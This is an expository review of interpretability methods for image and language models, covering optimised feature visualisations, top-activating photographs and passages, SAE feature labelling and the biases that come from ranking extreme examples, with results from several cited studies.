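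The strongest constraint short of using real photographs is to search only among images a generator can produce. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) did this in *DiG-IN* with Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise and a text prompt into a realistic picture over a series of steps. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted its starting noise and the numerical form of its prompt to raise the activation of one neuron in a classifier. The first prompt named an object from the neuron's five top training images, so the search started close to the images an ordinary ranking would select.

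The resulting images looked realistic and still excited the neurons more than the highest-scoring training photographs did. For four neurons that all responded to water, the method produced images of four different kinds of water, and each neuron responded only weakly to the images made for the other three. An earlier, less constrained method reached higher activations on another network, but its images consisted mostly of artificial patterns.

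This realism makes it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or the image generator. Images for one neuron had the malformed hands and feet that Stable Diffusion often produces, which is not evidence that the neuron detects malformed hands. Augustin and colleagues also acknowledge that they could miss something a neuron responds to if the generator cannot draw it.

### Testing the defence

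*Feature Visualization* argues that optimised images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show the dogs' faces too, so a unit's top photographs may not reveal which of the two it responds to. An optimised image can show eyes without a face. On this view, it doesn't matter that the image is extreme or strange, because its purpose is to isolate a cause.

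If the defence is right, people who have seen a unit's optimised images should be good at predicting how the unit will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on Inception V1, an image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that excite a unit most and nine that excite it least, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and 92% of the time with photographs from ImageNet. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

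People who already knew such networks did not do significantly better than people who didn't. Photographs also helped people more than optimised images did when the researchers hand-picked units whose optimised images looked easy to interpret.

The design favoured photographs in one respect, because the new images were also photographs from the extremes of the same collection. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs. But their experiment compares two kinds of extreme example, and participants never had to predict an intermediate activation, so a person could score 92% and still have little idea how the unit responds to most photographs. Borowski and colleagues say they designed the task to get the best possible performance.

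A later experiment tested this defence's claim about causes more directly. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excite a unit and made two copies of each. They placed a square patch on both copies, in the position that reduced the activation most on one and least on the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Anyone who knew what caused the response should have been able to tell which patch covered the cause.

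Four groups of 50 online participants each saw a different type of reference image: optimised images, top photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no reference images. The table gives the main results of both studies.

| Study and task | Optimised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues: pick the exciting photograph, 18 references, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
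| Same task and display, 23 other participants | 72% | 91% | – |
| Same task, one reference image, 23 participants | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: pick the less damaging patch, nine references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Optimised images helped in the patch task, but no more than photographs did. A simple rule, choosing the copy that hid less of the main object, scored 63% without any reference images. The margins of error are three to five percentage points, so a small advantage for optimised images could have gone unnoticed. The task also left little room for an advantage, since the two researchers who led the study scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Because the patch had a fixed size and shape, it could not always cover the cause exactly. Still, optimised images did not show the clear advantage they should have had on exactly this kind of question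 if the defence were right.

### Whether the network treats them as it treats photographs

An optimised image and a photograph can produce the same response in a network's final layer while exciting different units in earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for this in Inception V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They optimised an image for each class, then measured how similar its activations were, in every layer, to those of photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

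The optimised images had similarity scores close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that an optimised cat was about as similar to a real cat as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

One objection is that some difference between how the network processes optimised images and photographs is to be expected, because photographs of cats also contain sofas and carpets, which an image that isolated the cause would omit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as colours and edges may differ, but they argue that the similarity should at least be high in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and for many of those layers it wasn't. The objection therefore weakens their result but doesn't refute it.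 The check covers only one network and one way of making images. Its result matters most to someone who wants to know how the network recognises real cats, and less to someone who only wants to know whether a certain pattern can produce the answer "cat".

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose optimised images were unrelated to how the networks behaved on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues examine how much anyone could learn from extremes even if the search were perfect. They assume a viewer who has the highest-scoring image, the lowest-scoring image and both scores, and who must predict the score of any other image. Guessing halfway between the two scores is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The viewer cannot even be sure whether a new image scores closer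 to the top or to the bottom.

Images optimised to maximise or minimise a unit's score can fail to show how much each pixel contributes. Suppose a unit takes two pixels, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and its score is either 0.9p + 0.1q or 0.1p + 0.9q. Both versions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their optimised images are identical and show only that both pixels raise the score. But when p = 1 and q = 0, the first version gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. With a single pixel, the two extremes would be enough to determine a linear score, because two points fix a straight line.

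The theorems hold even if the viewer also knows that the network learned by minimising its errors on data. But they require a guarantee for every function of a given type, even on the worst possible new image, and they assume the viewer has no photographs and doesn't know which images are common. They therefore don't show how often a person would be wrong about an actual network, and participants in the human studies did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images alongside dataset examples to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

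### Matching ordinary images instead of maximising

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) largely gave up maximisation. They recorded the activations that a set of reference images, usually 50, produced in several layers, then adjusted a new image until its activations had a similar distribution. To do this, they sorted the activations in each channel (a group of neurons that respond to one pattern at different places) by size and reduced the squared differences between the new image's values and the reference values of the same rank.

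Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its activations at four places in a typical reference image are 9, 2, 1 and 0. An image that repeats an eye everywhere might give 9, 9, 9 and 8. Maximisation would favour this image, but matching the reference activations penalises it because the average squared difference is about 44. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so grass behind a bird gets little weight if the unit responds to beaks.

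The comparison covered several networks. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, against 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. CLIP's result is the better evidence because CLIP played no part in making the images. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, scored 100% with ResNet50 but only 29.9% with CLIP. On ViT-L-32, a network with a different design, VITAL scored 89.6% with the network itself and 56.0% with CLIP, which is lower than on ResNet50 but still far above MACO.

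In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's images higher than those of the rival methods, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images came closer to the true class. A second study, with 42 participants, followed the approach of Zimmermann and colleagues. For nine units inside ResNet50, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL's images and 88.9% with MACO's. Neither set of results includes a group that saw only photographs, so they don't show whether VITAL's images would beat photographs, the simple alternative that did better in 2020.

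An image optimised to excite a unit can still activate it less than real images do. For 90 units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues compared each method's images with the 50 real images that excited the unit most. A VITAL image had the higher activation about 56% of the time, and a MACO image only about 26% of the time, although MACO tries to maximise the activation and VITAL doesn't. MACO's constraints may have kept it from reaching high activations.

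VITAL gets its realism, and some of its biases, from its reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that excite the unit most, so the method carries over whatever is peculiar about those top-scoring patches.

Görgün and colleagues tested how much the reference images matter by adding images from outside the class. With 20 such images, CLIP's recognition rate for the optimised images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. The optimised images changed a good deal without affecting ResNet50's classification, so a high score alone cannot show which version is more faithful.

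Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between images that are easy to interpret and images that are faithful to the model. It appears in their images for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Matching all activations produced an image of a whole mushroom. When they counted only the activations that contributed to the class, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spores. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise, but the cap is probably closer to what the classifier uses.

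### What an optimised image can support

If an optimised image has a high score, its contents are enough to excite the unit. This is true however rare the image is, and choosing the image for its score does not weaken the claim, because the score is exact and the claim concerns only that image. However, a viewer who sees an eye in the image still has to check that the eye, and not some faint texture around it, produces the response.

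Augustin and colleagues ran such a check by altering an image of a fireboat to strengthen a combination of activations that counts towards the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, the boat remained visible and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier now labelled the image "great white shark". The right kind of water is therefore enough to produce that label, at least in that scene. This fault in the classifier would be worth knowing about even if such water were rare.

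What usually excites the unit also depends on which inputs are common. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an SAE feature in a diffusion model, which generates images over many steps. The feature was especially active around three of these steps, and at two of them the optimised images showed a human figure. Optimisation reached its highest activation, 6.7, at the step where the feature was least often among the most active features, so the activation it could reach was a poor guide to how often it was active.

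An optimised image can't show that its pattern is necessary, since the unit may respond just as strongly to something else. One image in *Feature Visualization* showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which made fur the likelier explanation. Requiring variety can itself add irrelevant details, so this explanation still had to be checked against photographs. They broadly supported it, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

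## The highest-ranked photographs for a visual feature

Most explanations of visual features come from ranking existing photographs, as in the lighthouse example, though researchers usually name the feature after what the top few have in common. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe this as common practice in *From Activation to Intervention*. Real photographs lack the artificial speckle that optimisation can produce. But the top few of 50,000 are still extreme cases, and which ones rank highest depends on the dataset and how the researcher computes the score.

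### One score per photograph

Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches and compute activations for each. A feature therefore has many activations per photograph, which researchers must reduce to one number to rank the photographs. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the mean over all patches. Gemma 3, one of the models they study, has 4,096 patches per image. A photograph in which a feature is active at 2 in every patch scores 2, while one in which it is active at 50 in 100 patches and at 0 elsewhere scores only about 1.2. Ranking by the most active patch would reverse the order.

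Ferrando and colleagues then show the top five photographs to a vision-language model, a language model connected to an image network, and ask it for one sentence describing what the marked regions have in common. They mark the regions in two ways. A heatmap overlays the active patches in green and leaves the rest of the photograph visible, and a mask hides every patch where the feature is inactive.

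Both kinds of marking assume that a feature is active in the same place as what activates it. This often fails in the later layers of a transformer, because each layer mixes information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature of the image-and-text model CLIP that they named "Despair". In one photograph, its most active patch was a piece of floor, but they traced the activation mainly to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature also needed a frowning face, and a mask that kept only the floor would have hidden both the pills and the face.

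Han and colleagues manually inspected the first 100 features of each layer. Features whose activation peaked away from the patches that caused it were rare before layer 9 but reached about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, but a more objective test supports the distinction between peak and cause. When they restored patches to a blank image one at a time, the feature's activation recovered faster if they started with the patches they had traced as causes rather than the most active ones.

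### What the dataset contributes

A ranking can return only photographs that are in the dataset. If the dataset has no lighthouses, a feature that responds to lighthouses will be named after whatever scores highest instead. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found a similar dependence on the dataset in three methods that use concept labels rather than top-ranked photographs. Each method's explanations of the same scene classifier changed greatly when the paper used a different dataset of labelled images.

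Ferrando and colleagues repeated their labelling with smaller pools of images and found that descriptions improved as the pool grew, with diminishing returns beyond about 15,000 images. Normally distributed scores would produce a similar pattern, because their average maximum grows slowly with the size of the pool. Heavy-tailed peculiarities would instead bring stranger images to the top of larger pools and make the descriptions worse. The averages showed no sign of this, though an average over thousands of features could hide some whose descriptions got worse.

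Researchers can also adjust for a property known to inflate scores before they rank the photographs. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a search through 1.2 million photographs for those that a model predicted would most excite individual visual neurons in monkeys. The researchers first rescaled every image to the same overall strength within the area the neuron responds to, so that no photograph could rank highest just because it had high contrast.

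### Grading a label on top photographs

Researchers usually check a label by showing people the top photographs and asking whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Suppose 100 of 50,000 photographs strongly activate a feature, and all 100 show a bird on a branch outdoors. The labels "bird", "branch" and "outdoors" all have perfect recall. If 3,000 photographs in the dataset show birds, the other 2,900 do not strongly activate the feature, but the raters never see them.

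An experiment in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compared descriptions based on the photographs ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 for each neuron with descriptions based on five random photographs. A model then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on the photographs ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. This test favoured the first set of descriptions because its photographs came from the same top 20. Even so, those descriptions had only a small lead for visual neurons, scoring 0.160 against 0.140. The lead was much larger for neurons that respond to text, at 0.240 against 0.149.

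### Steering a model that is looking at nothing

Ferrando and colleagues found a way to label a feature without ranking any photographs. They give a vision-language model a plain white image and add the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every position partway through the image network. The language model receives the altered activations and describes what the image appears to show. Because the description comes from an intervention, it doesn't depend on what else appears beside the concept in a dataset.

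In a combined method, they add the same direction while the model looks at the top five photographs. They tested all the methods on SAE features from Gemma 3 and a second model, InternVL3-14B, using four scores:

- Overlap compares the patches where the feature is active with the region that a separate program marks as matching the description. It is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, averaged over the top five photographs from a fresh set.
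- CLIP similarity measures how well the description matches the active regions of those photographs.
- Generated activation is the feature's average activation on images that Stable Diffusion produces from the description.
- The win rate is the probability that such an image excites the feature more than a random photograph does. Chance is 50%.

The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3.

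| Source of the description | Overlap | CLIP similarity | Generated activation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 67.5% |
| Top five, masks | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 72.3% |
| Top five, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.364 | 79.1% |
| Combined, masks | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 78.8% |
| Combined, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.505 | 83.8% |

The last two columns deserve the most weight. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions, which should produce useless descriptions. On a sample of 1,000 features, the descriptions from random directions still scored 0.149 for overlap and 0.179 for CLIP similarity, compared with 0.204 and 0.186 for those from real features. The difference was much clearer for generated activation, where random directions scored 0.008 and real features scored 0.353. Overlap and CLIP similarity also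 rely on top photographs, so they have the same weakness as the usual human check.

The combined method is clearly the best on the two scores that use generated images, and in InternVL3 it raised the win rate with heatmaps from 77.5% to 83.3%. But steering alone had higher overlap whenever the combined method used heatmaps, and in a later layer of Gemma 3 it had the highest overlap of all. Ferrando and colleagues' tables therefore don't quite support their claim that the combined method is best on every metric. Steering alone still mostly did worse than ordinary labelling from photographs.

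### Birds in place of branches

Steering has the largest advantage when the top photographs share a background. For one feature, the top five photographs led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues call the mistake in the first label contextual bias and don't use the term "winner's curse".

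To see how often this happens, the researchers took the 300 features on which the overlap scores of steering and top-five labelling differed most, and had Gemma 3 sort every label into background, animal or other. With heatmaps, 125 features got a background label from steering but an animal label from the top photographs. The paper gives this as 47.7%, which is almost certainly a misprint, because 125 out of 300 is 41.7%. The paper gives 41.7% for the same count in InternVL3, and its other percentages also fit a total of 300.

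Neither percentage applies to features in general, because the 300 features were picked for having the largest gaps between the two methods. They make up about 4% of the 7,690 working features in the SAE for Gemma 3. If the mistake occurred nowhere else, it would affect 1.6% of features. The true share may be well above that, but this analysis doesn't measure it. Picking the largest gaps also introduces its own winner's curse, because each overlap score comes from only five photographs, and features whose gaps are large partly by chance are more likely to be picked.

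The count also treats steering's labels as correct. It includes only features that steering labelled as background, so steering's error rate is 0% by definition, and a bird feature that steering mislabelled as branches would never be counted as a mistake. But those labels can be wrong. When Ferrando and colleagues showed the largest Gemma 3 model the white image without any steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described a blank. The poor results for random directions show that steering's labels depend on the feature, but not that each label is right.

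The comparison between masks and heatmaps is more convincing because it changes only what the model can see. With masks, the number of animal labels fell from 125 to 23 (7.7%). Hiding the surroundings removed most of these labels, as one would expect if the visible bird had caused them. But masks also gave Gemma 3 a lower win rate over all features than heatmaps did. With heatmaps, the combined method still gave 116 animal labels, only nine fewer than the photographs alone.

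### Why more photographs don't remove a shared context

The glare behind the lighthouse is peculiar to one photograph, so it is unlikely to recur in the rest of the top ten. The bird among the branches does recur there, because birds appear throughout the dataset's photographs of branches.

Suppose 90% of the photographs of branches in a dataset include a bird, and the bird has no effect on the feature. There is then a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of the top five photographs include a bird, whether the dataset has 5,000 photographs of branches or five million. Showing the top 20 helps a little, because there is an 88% chance that at least one lacks a bird. But on average 18 of them will include one, so "bird" will still look like the natural name for the feature. If every photograph of branches includes a bird, a ranking of any length can't show whether the feature responds to the branches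 or the bird.

The winner's curse in its usual sense applies to the glare, which raised the winning score, so a fresh test can expose it. It does not apply to the bird, which added nothing to the score. Testing the feature on fresh photographs of birds on branches will therefore reveal no problem. The error in labelling the feature "bird" appears only with a photograph such as one of a gull over open sea, where the feature does not activate.

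Separating two properties that occur together requires either photographs in which they occur apart or an intervention that changes only one of them. Gu and colleagues compared these approaches. Their intervention raises or lowers one SAE feature's activation in a real photograph, then uses a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. For one feature of bird photographs, the top examples had several possible explanations, including pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail and birds in flight. Raising the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responds to colour.

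The test used 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs for each. The network represented the two photographs in a pair similarly overall, but the feature's activation differed sharply between them. A language model was given some form of explanation of the feature and had to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for DINOv3, one of the two image networks studied, on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet.

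| Explanation shown | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top photographs | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding photographs with low activations raised accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and network, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Adding interventions to the top photographs changed accuracy by between −3.3 and +2.8 points. The low-activation photographs were therefore both simpler and more effective, although adding interventions to them usually raised accuracy a little further. The interventions may have helped less because they are imprecise. When Gu and colleagues checked whether steering a single feature in this way moved its activation in the intended direction, it did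 so only 64.4% of the time.

### Looking below the top

Low-activation photographs are useful partly because the highest activations are only a small part of what a feature does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a vision neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. The first finding is plausible. For example, if the top 0.1% of inputs have five times the average activation, they contribute only 0.5% of the total activation. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of a single one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that these linear explanations did best by a sizeable margin in a human study of five labelling methods.

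Some neurons also carry information in their lowest responses. *Letting the neural code speak* describes monkey neurons whose responses depend on how closely an image resembles both a preferred and a non-preferred feature. The photographs that excite such a neuron most show only its preferred feature, so the study also collected the photographs that suppress each neuron most.

A feature can activate strongly on a photograph and still have little effect on the network's prediction. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) therefore rank photographs by how much the feature contributes to a particular prediction. A feature for fur can then have different examples for the class "dog" than for another class. These examples better reflect how the network uses the feature, but they are still the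 extremes of a ranking, so a photograph can come out on top because of peculiarities that raise the feature's contribution.

Researchers have objected for years to showing only the highest-ranked photographs. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi argued that a good visualisation should also be informative for ordinary examples. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, they looked for the filter, or channel, whose strong activations best overlapped the outlines of dogs. They showed one photograph from each tenth of the range, from the poorest overlap to the best. The single filter's highlighted regions made sense only in the higher tenths, while a weighted combination of filters gave recognisable regions in most tenths.

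The tenths were based on overlap with the concept rather than activation, so the display shows how well a filter marks dogs but not what else activates it. The display also makes the single filter look better than it is, because Fong and Vedaldi left out photographs with no overlap. There were many of these, often because nothing in the photograph activated the filter strongly enough to count.

A later study, *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024), used a network with a known fault to test what the highest-ranked pictures fail to show. The network was a classifier trained on small pictures of squares, ovals and hearts. The training data were biased so that about 60% of the pictures followed a pattern, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, compared with the third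 expected by chance. The network's internal activations showed that it had partly learned position as well as shape.

The six pictures with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues then looked at six pictures with logits near zero, where the network's output favored neither answer. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Position probably matters little when a large square provides strong evidence of its shape, but can change the result when the evidence is weak. Six pictures illustrate this effect more than they measure it, but the same pattern appeared at other levels of bias.

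O'Mahony and colleagues went on to use mid-range photographs to repair classifiers. They collected training images with logits near zero, removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest by similarity and looked through the groups for signs of a shortcut. Among celebrity photographs, one group consisted of blond people with masculine features, which suggested that the network associated blond hair with women. They then retrained only the last layer on a balanced selection.

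Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 47.8% to 85.5% for hair colour, and from 68.4% to 87.8% for telling land birds from water birds, where most training photographs showed each kind against its usual background. Average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9% for hair colour and from 98.1% to 97.3% for birds. GEORGE, an earlier method that groups all the training images instead of only the mid-range ones, reached 53.7% and 76.2% for the worst-served groups. The two methods differ in other ways too, but O'Mahony and colleagues found no meaningful groups in the celebrity data when they included every photograph, because the common cases obscured the rare ones.

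## The highest-ranked text for a language-model feature

Researchers rank text much as they rank photographs, using a corpus (a large collection of text) instead of an image dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a paper by Google researchers, used four corpora instead of one to study BERT, an early Google language model. It found that the same neuron often seemed to mean something different in each corpus.

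The corpora were 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. On Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs, including ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have given the neuron a clear name.

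To find out how common this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer), and the rest were picked at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

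| Sentences shown | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top ten texts is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

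### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, one for each neuron, and places sentences with similar content near each other. Ranking sentences by a neuron's activation picks the points furthest along that neuron's dimension. These points often belong to a single cluster at the edge of the data, so the sentences share a topic. That topic may be unrelated to the neuron's activation on sentences elsewhere in the space.

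The four corpora also occupy different regions, so each has its own cluster at the edge. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The researchers give human error as a third cause, since some labellers saw patterns far more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

Some neurons do follow a concept in every corpus tested. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend in any single corpus, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. Chance would produce a trend in 1.7% of pairs in one corpus (2 of the 120 possible orders of five numbers) but in almost none across all four, so the shared trends are probably real. The test uses the whole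 range of activations, so a neuron's ten highest-scoring sentences may still have some other concept in common.

A few unusual sentences also ranked near the top for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. A sentence far from all the others tends to have extreme values on many neurons at once, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions took 48% of all top-ten places. This resembles an ordinary winner's curse, although the paper doesn't use the term. These outliers can't be the main cause of the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of the questions. New Quora questions probably wouldn't have exposed the illusion either, because that takes a different kind of data.

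### From top passages to a written description

Because SAEs have so many features, researchers usually have language models describe them. This is called automated interpretation. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score.

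Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested how the choice of passages affects the result. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and showed the explainer 40 passages per feature. The passages came from the top of the ranking, from evenly spaced levels of activation (quantiles), or at random from everything that activated the feature. They then scored each description in three ways:

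- Detection asks the scorer which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing marks words in each passage and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.
- Embedding turns the description and the passages into vectors and checks whether activating passages lie closer to the description.

The test used more than 500 features. Each had 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't, with ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The table gives median scores, and guessing would score about 0.5.

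| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that sampling more broadly significantly improves the scores, but their table supports this for only two of the three measures. On the third, embedding, the top passages scored highest. The differences are also small compared with the variation between features, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores for top passages ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing the explainer 40 passages instead of 10 raised the fuzzing score by 0.03, as much as replacing top passages with random ones did.

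Descriptions written from top passages were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature but missed more of the text that activates it weakly, a trade-off the medians don't show. For one feature, the top passages led to a description of buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top passages led to a good description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range led to a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

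### Whether the weak activations matter

The broader samples did better partly because the test gave each tenth of the range equal weight. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top passages alone would hide what a narrow description misses. Such tests are still in use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Its scorer had to separate ten top-activating examples from 15 random ones, and average accuracy was at least 88% on each kind of example. These results show that the descriptions fit the top examples, but give little information about the middle of the range.

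Focusing mostly on a feature's highest activations may be reasonable. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, used another model to grade how well about 1,000 activating examples matched each feature's description. The match was good at high activations and weaker at low ones. The paper argues that the weaker match isn't very worrying, because very weak activations probably mean little and the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

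Focusing on a feature's strongest activations is reasonable for any one passage. But weak activations are far more numerous, and their combined effect can be larger, as Oikarinen and Weng found for vision neurons. Language-model features may differ. Starting with the strongest activations may still be the best way to find the cause of one striking output.

Other researchers have tried to keep the clarity of top passages while covering more of what a feature does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature has one dominant meaning and some minor ones, descriptions from top passages almost always capture only the dominant one. Its method samples passages from the whole range of activations and groups them by which earlier features produced the activation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also groups passages and writes one description per group, which should help with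 a feature like the one for "buffer" and "Buffy". But it takes its 1,000 passages from the top 1% and describes each group from its 20 highest members. It therefore covers more kinds of strong activation but still leaves out weak ones.

The scorer's task can also be too easy. A feature is typically active on less than 0.1% of text, so random inactive passages tend to be about something else, and the scorer can rule them out with even a loose description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. It also takes the test passages from articles the explainer did not read, and has two language models score each other's descriptions.

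### How much a score depends on the draw

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* draws ten passages at random from each feature's top hundred. It measures how much the scores change with the corpus, the draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, and compares these effects with that of the SAE's design. It covers two language models and four scores, including simulation, in which the scorer predicts the activation on every token.

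The choices of method together affected every score more than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the SAE's design accounted for less than 7%. A difference between two SAEs' scores may therefore come from the passages drawn rather than from the SAEs.

Average scores hardly showed the problem. The average detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora, while the scores of individual features changed a lot. The study measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features. Across draws, it was about zero for simulation, and for detection it was 0.18 on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger.

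These figures imply that anyone who picks out the most interpretable features faces the classical winner's curse, in which noise inflates the top scores. With a correlation of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.10 above average on one draw should score only about 0.02 above average on the next. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance, or less.

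The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed, so much of the instability probably comes from the passages used for scoring. The study used one scorer, one layer per model, and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact shares may not hold in other set-ups. Averages over several hundred features, like those of Paulo and colleagues, are much steadier than any single feature's score.

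### Labels outside the text they came from

A description that scores well can still fail on a different kind of text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

The test used 300 sentences and SAE features from Gemma 3. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published labels described a topic, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. In the deepest layer tested, the features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of Russian originals, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic.

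Karne notes that the comparison between languages exaggerates the gap, because only features active on English and Russian were selected. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this flaw. In a manual check, the labels mostly fitted their own top passages, so rereading those passages would not have revealed the failures. The most likely reason for the failures is that the model saw little Cyrillic Serbian in training. Karne suggests drawing top passages from several languages but hasn't tested whether that gives better labels.

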